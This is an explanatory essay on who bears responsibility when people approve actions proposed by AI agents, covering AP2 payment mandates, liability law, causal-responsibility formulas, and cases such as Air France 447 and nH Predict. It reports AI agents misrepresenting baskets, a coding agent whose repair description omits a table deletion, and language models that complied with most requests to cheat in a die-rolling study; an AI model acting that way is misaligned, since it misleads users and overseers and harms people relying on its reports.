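Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that shops and payment companies could check what a user had authorised an AI agent to buy. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets technical standards. The protocol records consent in *mandates*, digital documents with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone detect later changes.

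The first version of AP2 had a "Cart Mandate" for a user who approves a specific basket and an "Intent Mandate" for one who describes a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these closed and open mandates, and has separate ones for the goods and the payment. When the user is present, the process works as follows:

1. The shop signs a checkout listing the goods and the price.
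2. The shopping agent passes this to a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, so that the agent cannot misrepresent the basket.
3. The user approves it, and their device signs mandates tied to that exact checkout.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the sale.

A user who will be absent signs open mandates that limit the purchase. The agent later fills a basket and signs closed mandates itself, and the shop and payment companies check that the purchase is within the limits. Version 0.2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, so they are usually much narrower than a standing permission for a coding agent. An agent may not use open mandates for a second basket unless the first attempt was rejected.

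Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as "a durable record of consent". That description is too strong when the user approves a specific basket. The signature is good evidence that the screen displayed the basket and that somebody unlocked the device to approve it, but not that anyone read it. In AP2's example, an agent picks blue shoes when the user wanted red, and the user approves the basket. The mandate then shows blue shoes with the user's signature, which helps the shop in a dispute even if the user never noticed the colour.

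Advance authorisation can protect the user better. If the user's mandate specifies red shoes and the agent buys blue ones while the user is away, comparing the mandate with the basket exposes the mistake. But the comparison works only for limits that software can check. In another of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. A program can check the price, but whether a side seat in row 5 is closer than a central one in row 9 depends on how the user would measure distance.

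The ticket seller may respond by calling the user back to choose among three sets of seats. AP2 describes the user's choice as "evidence that the user knows exactly what they are getting", and it may well be if the user reads the descriptions. But the seller chose which three sets to show and, like the officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model, can choose to show only expensive ones. Or the seller may fill the order with the cheapest tickets that qualify, without asking the user.

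### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

AP2 provides evidence for disputes, but its first version leaves each payment network to decide who loses the money. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* (Suresh), the head of agentic commerce at the payment company Worldpay reports that Visa, Mastercard and American Express have launched frameworks for agent transactions, but that it is still largely undecided who bears the loss in a dispute.

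Existing payment law partly settles when a person is bound, and much depends on whether the payment counts as authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that US law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transactions to $50 on credit cards and up to $500 on debit cards. Those limits apply when a thief uses the card, but they usually won't help someone who gave an agent their card details and dislikes what it bought.

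*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a review of the American rules by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the law between users and their banks is largely settled. A person who gives payment credentials to an agent is generally responsible to the bank for what the agent does, even if it exceeds its instructions. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026) finds that British law also ordinarily binds consumers once they authenticate a payment, regardless of who or what filled the basket. The table shows who tends to bear the loss when the payment was authorised but the purchase was wrong.

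| How the user paid | Who tends to bear the loss |
|---|---|
| US debit card or transfer from a consumer account | The user |
| US credit card | The user, unless they can show that they did not accept the goods or that the shop did not deliver as agreed; then usually the shop |
| US wire transfer or business payment order | The user, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith |
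| UK bank transfer, direct debit or most debit cards | The user, who has paid and must seek a refund |
| UK credit card | Commonly the card issuer while it investigates; the final result depends on the dispute |

The Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, disputes that the American position is settled. It argues that Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, provides no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity. The rule does make consumers liable when a relative or co-worker they trusted with a card spends too much. Goodwin's reading extends this liability to software agents, and it seems likely to prevail because the bank is in the same position in both cases. But the reading is harder to defend as fair, because people know their relatives' habits far better than they know an agent's.

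Goodwin regards the dispute between the user and the agent's provider as unresolved. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. That seems right, because nobody buys a ticket for a flight they cannot catch, and the provider could have built in a check on connection times far more easily than each user could have thought to ask for one.

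British remedies against the provider are weak. Coyle expects many such errors to count as poor performance of a service, for which the remedies are a repeat performance or a lower price. Neither helps much when the agent has spent £900 on non-refundable tickets. The EU's revised product liability rules extend strict liability to software but do not cover money lost solely through a payment error. Coyle warns that responsibility may therefore fall on users and payment companies rather than on the developers whose systems made the decisions.

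Open mandates could make one type of loss easier to assign. Under AP2, the shop must check the basket against the user's limits before it completes the sale. If the user set a limit of $1,000 and the shop sold the agent tickets for $1,400, the shop skipped a check that would have prevented the loss, so payment networks could reasonably make the shop bear it.

### Selecting an AI output does not make someone its author

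Copyright law treats selection differently. The US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report on copyright and artificial intelligence (January 2025) that writing prompts and selecting an output do not by themselves make someone an author. Copyright protects a human's original expression, and with current tools a prompt leaves most of the expression to the machine.

The report illustrates this with a generated picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt specified all of those things but not the cat's breed, size or pose, and nobody had asked for the human hand that appeared. Generating more versions does not solve the problem, because the user is still waiting to see what the machine produces. The Office also rejected a comparison with Jackson Pollock, whose splattered paint was partly unpredictable, because Pollock chose the colours, built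 up the layers and directed the paint with his own movements.

Photographers who take hundreds of pictures of a bird and keep one have normally also chosen the position, lens and moment. Their claim to authorship therefore does not rest on picking the best frame, which weakens the example for supporters of broader protection who might cite it. The Office accepted that prompts might one day give users enough control. It also accepts that people can claim authorship of what they add to an output, or of a creative arrangement of several outputs. In 2023, it registered the text and arrangement of a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures that the author had generated with the image program Midjourney.

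A designer who picks one of four generated logos may have no copyright in it, but could still be liable for publishing it if it copies someone else's drawing. Under American law, the owner of the drawing does not have to prove that the designer knew the logo was copied. The designer could have prevented the harm to the owner by rejecting the logo, even without having helped draw it. A copyright would let the designer stop other people from copying the logo, and the designer has not contributed the expression needed to justify that power.

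## Measuring how much the person's choice contributed to the outcome

Drawing a logo and failing to reject it are very different contributions to the harm it causes. Engineers and computer scientists have tried to quantify *causal responsibility*, which is how much a person's choice influenced the outcome. This is distinct from whether the person deserves blame or owes damages.

### The entropy formula

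One measure comes from two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, whose final version appeared in 2020, calculate the person's share from *entropy*, which is how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. A certain result has an entropy of zero. A result that could equally well be any of eight actions has an entropy of three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the action. If p(z) is the probability of each result z, then:

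H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Let Z be the action that finally runs, and let Y be everything the machine computed and proposed. H(Z) is the uncertainty of an observer who knows only how often each action runs. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows Y. The person's share is the ratio of the two:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The person's share is 0 if the machine's output settles the action, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the action is independent of the output, because knowing the output doesn't help an observer predict the action. Douer and Meyer assume that the system adds no noise, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the person. The result is an average over many decisions, intended for designers and regulators comparing systems in advance.

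### A weapon system that classifies targets

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as something that resembles one. A person decides whether to engage the object, using the machine's classification and some independent information. The person and the machine each have a *detection sensitivity*, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between their average readings for targets and non-targets. In the main calculation, one object in five is a target, and the person and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is.

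The person's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and it is close to zero when the machine's is more than triple. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor. The share is higher when both are poor because the machine's answer adds little to what the person can see.

These figures change if the person and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the person. The person's share is under 10% when both require similar evidence before calling something a target, but it rises to 40% or 50% when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. A person who thinks the machine fires too readily has a reason to overrule it, however well it distinguishes targets from non-targets. An employee who cares far more about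 old bookings than a coding agent's developer did has a similar reason to overrule the agent.

Douer and Meyer also compare a system that fires only if the person authorises it with one that fires unless the person aborts. Both can give the person the same share, because the same information passes between person and machine before the person decides. This result leaves out timing, so a Patriot crew with seconds to abort a launch would get the same score as a crew with all the time it needed to authorise one, if the two crews made the same decisions.

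### Random choices in an invented example

Some invented numbers show what raises the score. Suppose a machine proposes one of eight actions, all equally likely, and the person either lets it run or rejects it, in which case nothing happens. The person rejects 3% of the proposals at random, without reading them. The uncertainty about whether a given proposal will run is 0.194 bits, so:

Resp(Z) = 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.97 × 3) ≈ 0.06.

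If the person rejects 39% at random, the same calculation gives 0.965 / (0.965 + 0.61 × 3), or about 0.35. Claude Code users reject permission prompts and whole plans at these two rates, though presumably not at random.

Suppose the machine offers one of eight equally likely lists, each with three actions, and no action appears on more than one list. There are then 24 possible actions, and a person who picks at random from whichever list is offered scores log 3 / log 24, again about 0.35. The table adds other kinds of behavior.

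| What the person does | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|
| Rejects 3% of single proposals at random | 0.06 |
| Rejects 39% of single proposals at random | 0.35 |
| Authorises every single proposal they see, but misses 30% of the requests | 0.30 |
| Never vetoes a single proposal, and misses 30% of the notices | 0 |
| Picks at random from lists of three | 0.35 |
| Always picks the action on the list that is easiest to undo | 0 |
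| Picks at random from eight lists of ten near-identical actions | 0.53 |

The formula therefore counts noise as contribution. Someone who misses requests to authorise an action gets a substantial share of the contribution, because the actions they miss don't run. The same person gets no share if they miss notices in a veto window. Authorisation and veto are equivalent only when the person makes a decision each time.

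A person who always picks the action that is easiest to undo scores zero, even if they read every list carefully, because anyone who knows that habit and sees the list can predict the choice. Zero may be the right score for a designer's purposes, since a line of code could apply the same rule. But the score is a poor guide to consent, because a person who follows a firm and sensible rule has a better claim to have approved the action than someone who picks at random.

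The last row shows how a developer could raise a user's score without giving the user any more control. Ten versions of one repair count as ten actions even though they differ only in the name of the new table. The score depends on how finely someone divides the actions, and the formula doesn't determine which differences matter.

### Separating judgement from noise

An investigator could deal with part of this problem by dividing the remaining uncertainty in two. Let S be whether a proposal is sound. Then:

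H(Z|Y) = I(Z;S|Y) + H(Z|Y,S).

The term I(Z;S|Y) measures the part of the person's choice that depends on whether the proposal is sound, and H(Z|Y,S) measures the rest, including noise. Suppose 3% of the proposals for each of the eight actions are bad. A person who rejects exactly those proposals and a person who rejects 3% at random both have a Resp of 0.06. Each person's choice contributes 0.194 bits, but these belong entirely to I(Z;S|Y) for the first person and entirely to H(Z|Y,S) for the second.

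The drawback is that the investigator has to know which proposals were bad. Planted test cases could provide this information, as they could when measuring the share of bad proposals that people reject.

Even the divided score would not distinguish the two housing officials if every ranking were sound. Both would pick the top-ranked decision each time and score zero, although only the careful one would have noticed a mistake. The undivided formula is closer to the SCHUFA judgment, which also depended on how far decisions relied on a score.

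### Stable behaviour and rational users

The formula also requires a *stationary* process, one whose probabilities stay the same over time, but people learn and get tired. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so one figure for the whole session would not describe its start or its end well. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the share stabilizes. This works better for learning, which eventually levels off, than for a rare emergency.

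The general formula doesn't assume that people are rational, but the weapon calculation assumes a person who knows exactly how reliable the machine is and combines its answer perfectly with their own information. Even then, the share doesn't measure what the person intended or knew about an action's effects. The employee who picked C without knowing that the agent would delete the old table could have the same share as one who wanted the table gone.

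### Laboratory tests of the predictions

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether an item was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated aid's classification of the item.

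The heights of intact and defective items overlapped a lot for half the students, giving them a sensitivity of 1, and less for the other half, giving them 2.3. Every student worked with a weak aid (sensitivity 1) and an accurate one (2.3). The researchers calculated each student's share from the last 50 of the 100 decisions made with each aid, because most of the learning was over by then. In a second experiment, 30 more students did the harder version with two accurate aids. One aid had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective and flagged 65% of the intact items.

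| Student's sensitivity | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | Accurate, low threshold | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured shares is 0.98, but this makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. It is based on six averages and shows only that the shares rise and fall together. Two of the predictions are more than 30 percentage points too low, both for people with poor information and a good aid, such as a hotel receptionist supervising a coding agent.

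These students overestimated their own ability and gave the aid too little weight. With the accurate aid in the first experiment, the students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, below the aid's 2.3 alone, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. Their share was almost four times the predicted share, and the extra contribution made the results worse. A regulator who required a minimum human share could cause more errors.

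Differences between the tasks could explain why the students showed distrust while people in a simulated flight task showed automation bias. The students had to judge every rectangle and learned after each answer whether they were right, so they had no long quiet periods in which they might stop looking.

Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had contributed. Across the six conditions, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. If this holds elsewhere, advertising an agent as highly capable could make its users feel less responsible, regardless of how much they contribute.

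Most of the participants were engineering students, the stakes were small, and every decision had the same two possible answers. The aid suggested an answer but didn't generate the options, so the experiments didn't test how well the model predicts people's share when a machine determines their options.

### Would a different choice have changed the result?

An older measure starts from a single event. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, call a person's act decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If it wasn't decisive, they count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would have made it so. The person's degree of responsibility is:

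1 / (N + 1).

In an election won 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters was decisive, so N is 0 and each scores 1. In an election won 11 to 0, five other people would have had to change sides before any one vote was decisive, so N is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

The employee who picked C scores 1 for the deletion of the old table, since picking A or B would have prevented it. A tester who approves a dangerous command also scores 1 if refusing would have stopped it. The same tester might have an entropy score near zero over a whole session. These scores are compatible, since the tester's click caused the command to run even though anyone could have predicted that click from the machine's proposals.

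For approval screens, the counterfactual measure has the opposite weakness to the entropy formula, because it gives the full score to every click that could have stopped an action, even if the person gave it no thought. The scores also need not add up to 1. When two people approve a payment, each scores 1 if both approvals were required, and 1/2 if either would have been enough.

Douer and Meyer object that the measure applies to one known set of actions in a deterministic world, but designers need to know what will happen on average. They add that people and machines mostly do interdependent work, so neither simply replaces or completes the other.

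*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises a different problem. Suppose a deletion could have been prevented only if the developer had added a pause and at least one of two reviewers had then objected. The developer and both reviewers each score 1/2, since each could have prevented the deletion only if one other party had also acted differently. But preventing the deletion required the developer and only one of the reviewers. The paper proposes a method based on the Shapley value, which averages the difference each party makes over all the orders in which the parties could act. Here it would give the developer 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6, which seems more accurate.

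Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a second quantity, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

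An employee who thought there was a 5% chance that C would delete the old table would have a degree of blame of 0.05. An employee who never thought of deletion would have a degree of zero, unless the investigator used the beliefs a careful person would have held. Despite its name, the degree of blame doesn't determine whether anyone deserves moral blame.

Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But people also seem to care whether the party they are judging is human. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system told a person to make money and either specified hacking bank accounts or let them choose the method. Other participants had judged cases in which a person instructed an AI system. Participants judged the human as more causal when the two swapped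 roles, even though the contributions were meant to be equivalent. Neither formula accounts for whether a party is human.

### Scoring one past decision

An accident inquiry usually concerns one decision, so an average over many decisions is of little use. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two scores for a single event. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. The second, called reasonability, compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available one.

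In Douer and Meyer's example, a warning system reports a problem. The chance that the problem is real is 72% based on the system's evidence alone and 1% based on the person's own observation alone. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's figure. From these distances, they calculate that the person supplied 79% of the information. The person ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real.

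With the payoffs in the example, ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it had an expected value of −8.4. Ignoring it therefore gets a reasonability score of 1, despite the bad result. This protects people from being judged in hindsight, as Hawley saw in the Army's inquiry into the F-18. The employee who knew only what was in the coding agent's three descriptions would have an information share of zero, since all the evidence came from the agent.

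The reasonability score depends on the units used for payoffs, because it is the exponential of the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. In the example, acting on the warning scores almost zero because its expected value is 16 below the best action's. If the investigator divided every payoff by 100, as when changing cents into dollars, the gap would be 0.16 and the same choice would score about 0.85. The two actions would still rank in the same order, but a court should not treat the score as a degree of reasonableness. Both scores also assume that the investigator can reconstruct what the person knew, which is difficult if people misremember their own choices as readily as they did in the experiments on choice blindness.

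### Counting the options someone takes away

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures one party's causal responsibility by how much its conduct reduces the actions open to others in the same space, as when a car blocks a cyclist's way. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies the idea to groups, whose members may together block a path that none of them would block alone.

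This approach was designed for movement, but it could also suit an agent that shortlists repairs. If the employee could have chosen among 20 workable repairs and the agent showed three, the agent removed 17 of them, and a measure of this kind would count that against the agent even if the employee then chose freely. Someone would still have to establish what the 20 repairs were. The result would also depend on whether the shortlist is compared with everything the agent could have offered or with what the person could have done without the agent. Under the second comparison, a receptionist who could not have found any of the repairs alone gained three options.

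## Who answers when a selected action causes harm

An injured person cannot learn from a causal score whom to ask for an explanation or for money. Suppose the table that the coding agent deleted held bookings missing from the copy, and forty families arrive at hotels with no rooms for them. Four parties contributed to the deletion. The employee picked C, the employer runs the reservations business, a developer built the agent, and a contractor (the deployer) installed it and set its permissions.

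| Party | What it controlled | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The pick of C | Why C looked better than A and B |
| Employer | Training, workload and who used the agent | Why someone without database training was choosing repairs |
| Deployer | The agent's permissions and the backups | Why the agent could delete a table without asking |
| Developer | How the agent describes and carries out repairs | Why the description of C left out the deletion |

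Loi and Spielkamp divide accountability into responsibility, answerability and being open to sanctions. Answerability requires someone able and willing to give reasons and someone entitled to ask for them. The families might be entitled to reasons only from the reservations company. The employee could truthfully say that searches were failing and C looked best, but this would not explain the deletion, which the employee knew nothing about.

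Sanctions also differ in what they require. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Criminal punishment usually requires more of the person punished, such as knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. The person who should explain a decision may therefore not be the one who should pay for the harm or go to prison.

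### The case for holding the selector to account

US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. A similar rule for approval screens, making the person who approves an action responsible for it, would have some advantages. That person could have prevented the harm by refusing, and everyone would know in advance who had to answer for a decision. Skitka and colleagues also found that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for their accuracy.

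Relying on a machine is itself a choice. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the result and can't blame the coin. The paper also says that a pilot has a duty, before a flight, to check whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, or to have someone else check. If he doesn't, and the systems later prevent him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for it even if he could do nothing in the last few seconds.

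These arguments are less convincing when someone else has set the options. In an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, a captain tells a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot. If Jim refuses, the captain will shoot them all. Jim decides which prisoner dies, but the philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain, who created the choice, responsible for the threat. An employee choosing among three repairs faces no such threat but still has no say in what the agent left out.

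The duty to check also depends on other people. A pilot can't inspect every part of an aircraft and has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make the operator's checks impossible or unduly difficult. A developer whose agent describes a repair without mentioning that it deletes something has obstructed the user's check in roughly this way.

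### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, which continues to look faultless.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks but had not shut down the reactor to fix it. A presidential commission described these wider problems but concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines.

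Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer switched to a mode without its usual protections. One pilot raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Much of the American news coverage focused on the pilots.

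Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. Operators can therefore be moral crumple zones and still deserve some of the blame, though how much requires a separate argument. Her other examples include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off. According to police, the safety driver had been streaming a television show. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. She may have deserved her sentence, but Elish's concern would still apply if punishing her made it easier to overlook the decisions of Uber's engineers and managers.

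In 2015, the carmaker Tesla proposed something close to an approval screen. Before the car changed lanes by itself, the driver would have to "sign off" by using the turn signal. This would be a useful safeguard if the driver looked in the mirror first, but if the driver had stopped paying attention, it would do little except provide evidence that they had agreed.

Operators do not always absorb the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer in its headline. The technicians also could notice the error only through patients' reports of pain. The case suggests that early investigation can protect operators. Elish discusses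 only a few well-known accidents, however, so her article can't establish how often operators are blamed unfairly.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for people to have meaningful control over an automated system.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

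An investigator can test for tracking by asking what the system would have done if the reasons or the facts had been different. Good results alone don't show tracking. Researchers once trained a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but only by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. The coding agent fails the test because it would have deleted the old table whether or not the employee wanted to keep it.

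Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know an autonomous weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know that they must answer for its use but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. The deletion could have happened in the same way if the developer knew that the agent deletes old tables but considered this the user's decision, while the employee felt responsible for the database but did not know about the deletion.

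An inquiry into such a gap can look at earlier decisions. A drunk driver who cannot control the car may still be responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink. Likewise, an investigator can ask who created a situation in which nobody understood the repair. It might be the employer, who let untrained staff use the agent, or the developer, who wrote short descriptions to avoid alarming customers.

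The account does not specify whose reasons a system should track. A developer who wants few interruptions could build an agent that tracks this aim perfectly while ignoring what its users want. People can also easily say after an accident that somebody was "in a position to understand" the danger. The two conditions do not determine how to divide £10,000 in damages among four parties.

This is still the most convincing of the three positions for deciding who deserves blame. It takes account of early decisions, which the last-word rule ignores, and it allows several people to be responsible at once. It also still holds an operator responsible if they understood the danger and went ahead anyway. The last-word rule is more useful for deciding who must explain a selection, since only the selector can say why they made it. For damages, courts could borrow the contract-law idea of charging whoever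 could most easily have prevented the loss.

### Blame when a person and a machine both err

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. They rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in. The machine's score combined ratings of the car and of the company that made it.

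When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally. When both had, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants). They also blamed a machine less when it shared control with a person. A machine that was driving received a blame rating of 68 if another machine was on standby but 57 if a human was, although it behaved identically in both cases. Participants thought humans and machines equally competent, so a low opinion of machines does not explain the result.

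The human on standby is in the same position as someone who lets a veto window pass. A company that adds a person with a veto may therefore be blamed less for its product's mistakes, even if that person never prevents one. This supports Elish's argument, though participants were rating short stories, not deciding a lawsuit. A third study, about cars that had to hit either one pedestrian or five, found no difference between humans and machines.

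Participants even assigned some blame to people riding in fully automated cars, who had no control. Awad and colleagues suggest that participants thought these passengers implicitly accepted some responsibility by getting in. But few passengers would agree that they had consented to be held responsible for the driving.

### Doctors who follow or reject an AI finding

Mock-juror studies have examined cases in which a doctor disagrees with a machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

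| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem, but the radiologist rejected its finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Agreeing with a mistaken AI did little to protect the radiologist from blame, compared with using no AI. Rejecting a correct AI finding drew considerably more blame. At least in the brain-bleed case, participants were more forgiving if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

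In an earlier experiment on medical treatment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care made doctors safer from liability, but they did not gain similar protection by rejecting advice to depart from it.

These results give doctors a reason to accept a machine's proposal even when they doubt it. A radiologist who rejects 99 false alarms and one real tumour may be sued over the tumour, and the jury may never hear about the 99 patients who avoided unnecessary tests. Showing jurors the AI's error rate would help, as would notes the radiologist made at the time explaining the decision.

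### People who leave the cheating to the machine

Some selectors choose vague options to avoid asking openly for something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people rolled a die ten times and reported the results. For each roll, they were paid the number they reported in US cents, so an honest player would earn about 35 cents, while one who always reported a six would earn 60.

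In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 participants to four conditions. One group reported their own rolls, and the others delegated the reports to a machine in different ways. The last column gives the approximate share who were honest or told the machine to be.

| How people reported | What they decided | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Each number | 95% |
| By writing rules | What the machine should report for each roll | 75% |
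| By choosing training data | Which of three example datasets the machine should copy | 50% |
| By setting a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Choosing among three datasets resembles choosing among three repairs, because the machine works out the details. But the participants could tell roughly what they were choosing. When the researchers asked a separate group what each dataset would make the machine do, the most common answers were correct. Someone who turned the dial to profit therefore can't easily claim to be a moral crumple zone.

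The results were different when people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from other people. Köbis and colleagues found that three of the four language models they tested complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and the fourth with 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by obeying. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

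A person who receives a dishonest order can refuse it, which gives whoever issued it a second chance to think. A developer who removes that safeguard shares responsibility for what follows, as does a designer who offers a "maximize profit" setting without stating what the machine may do to achieve it. An employee who picks a repair labelled "fastest fix" could be equally vague about what the repair will sacrifice, but may not be trying to hide anything. To judge whether they were, an investigator would need to know what the employee expected the label to mean.

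### The nH Predict lawsuit

The program nH Predict helps estimate how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages this care for members of the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans that provide public health benefits. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. Patients and their families sued the same month, alleging that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to deny care.

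For a stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A target that narrow makes more sense as an average over many patients than as a limit for each one. If it was an average, an employee who let one patient stay ten days longer than the estimate would have had to offset this with shorter stays for others. Each decision could then look individual even though the average stay closely followed the program's estimates.

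"The naviHealth Predict tool is not used to make coverage determinations," a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division said, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the program as a support tool that helps patients and care teams plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's information individually. New doctors receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

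The reports of targets and the company's account could both be true. A coordinator can keep a patient's stay near the estimate by approving care up to that point and then referring the case to a doctor. The doctor would make every denial, as UnitedHealth Group maintains, but the program would influence which patients faced one. An investigator who looked only at the doctor's signature would miss the coordinator's decision to refer the case. The court has not decided whether coordinators actually worked this way.

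The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept this promise. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which the company had argued were irrelevant and sensitive. The order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence about any targets, but does not find that targets existed.

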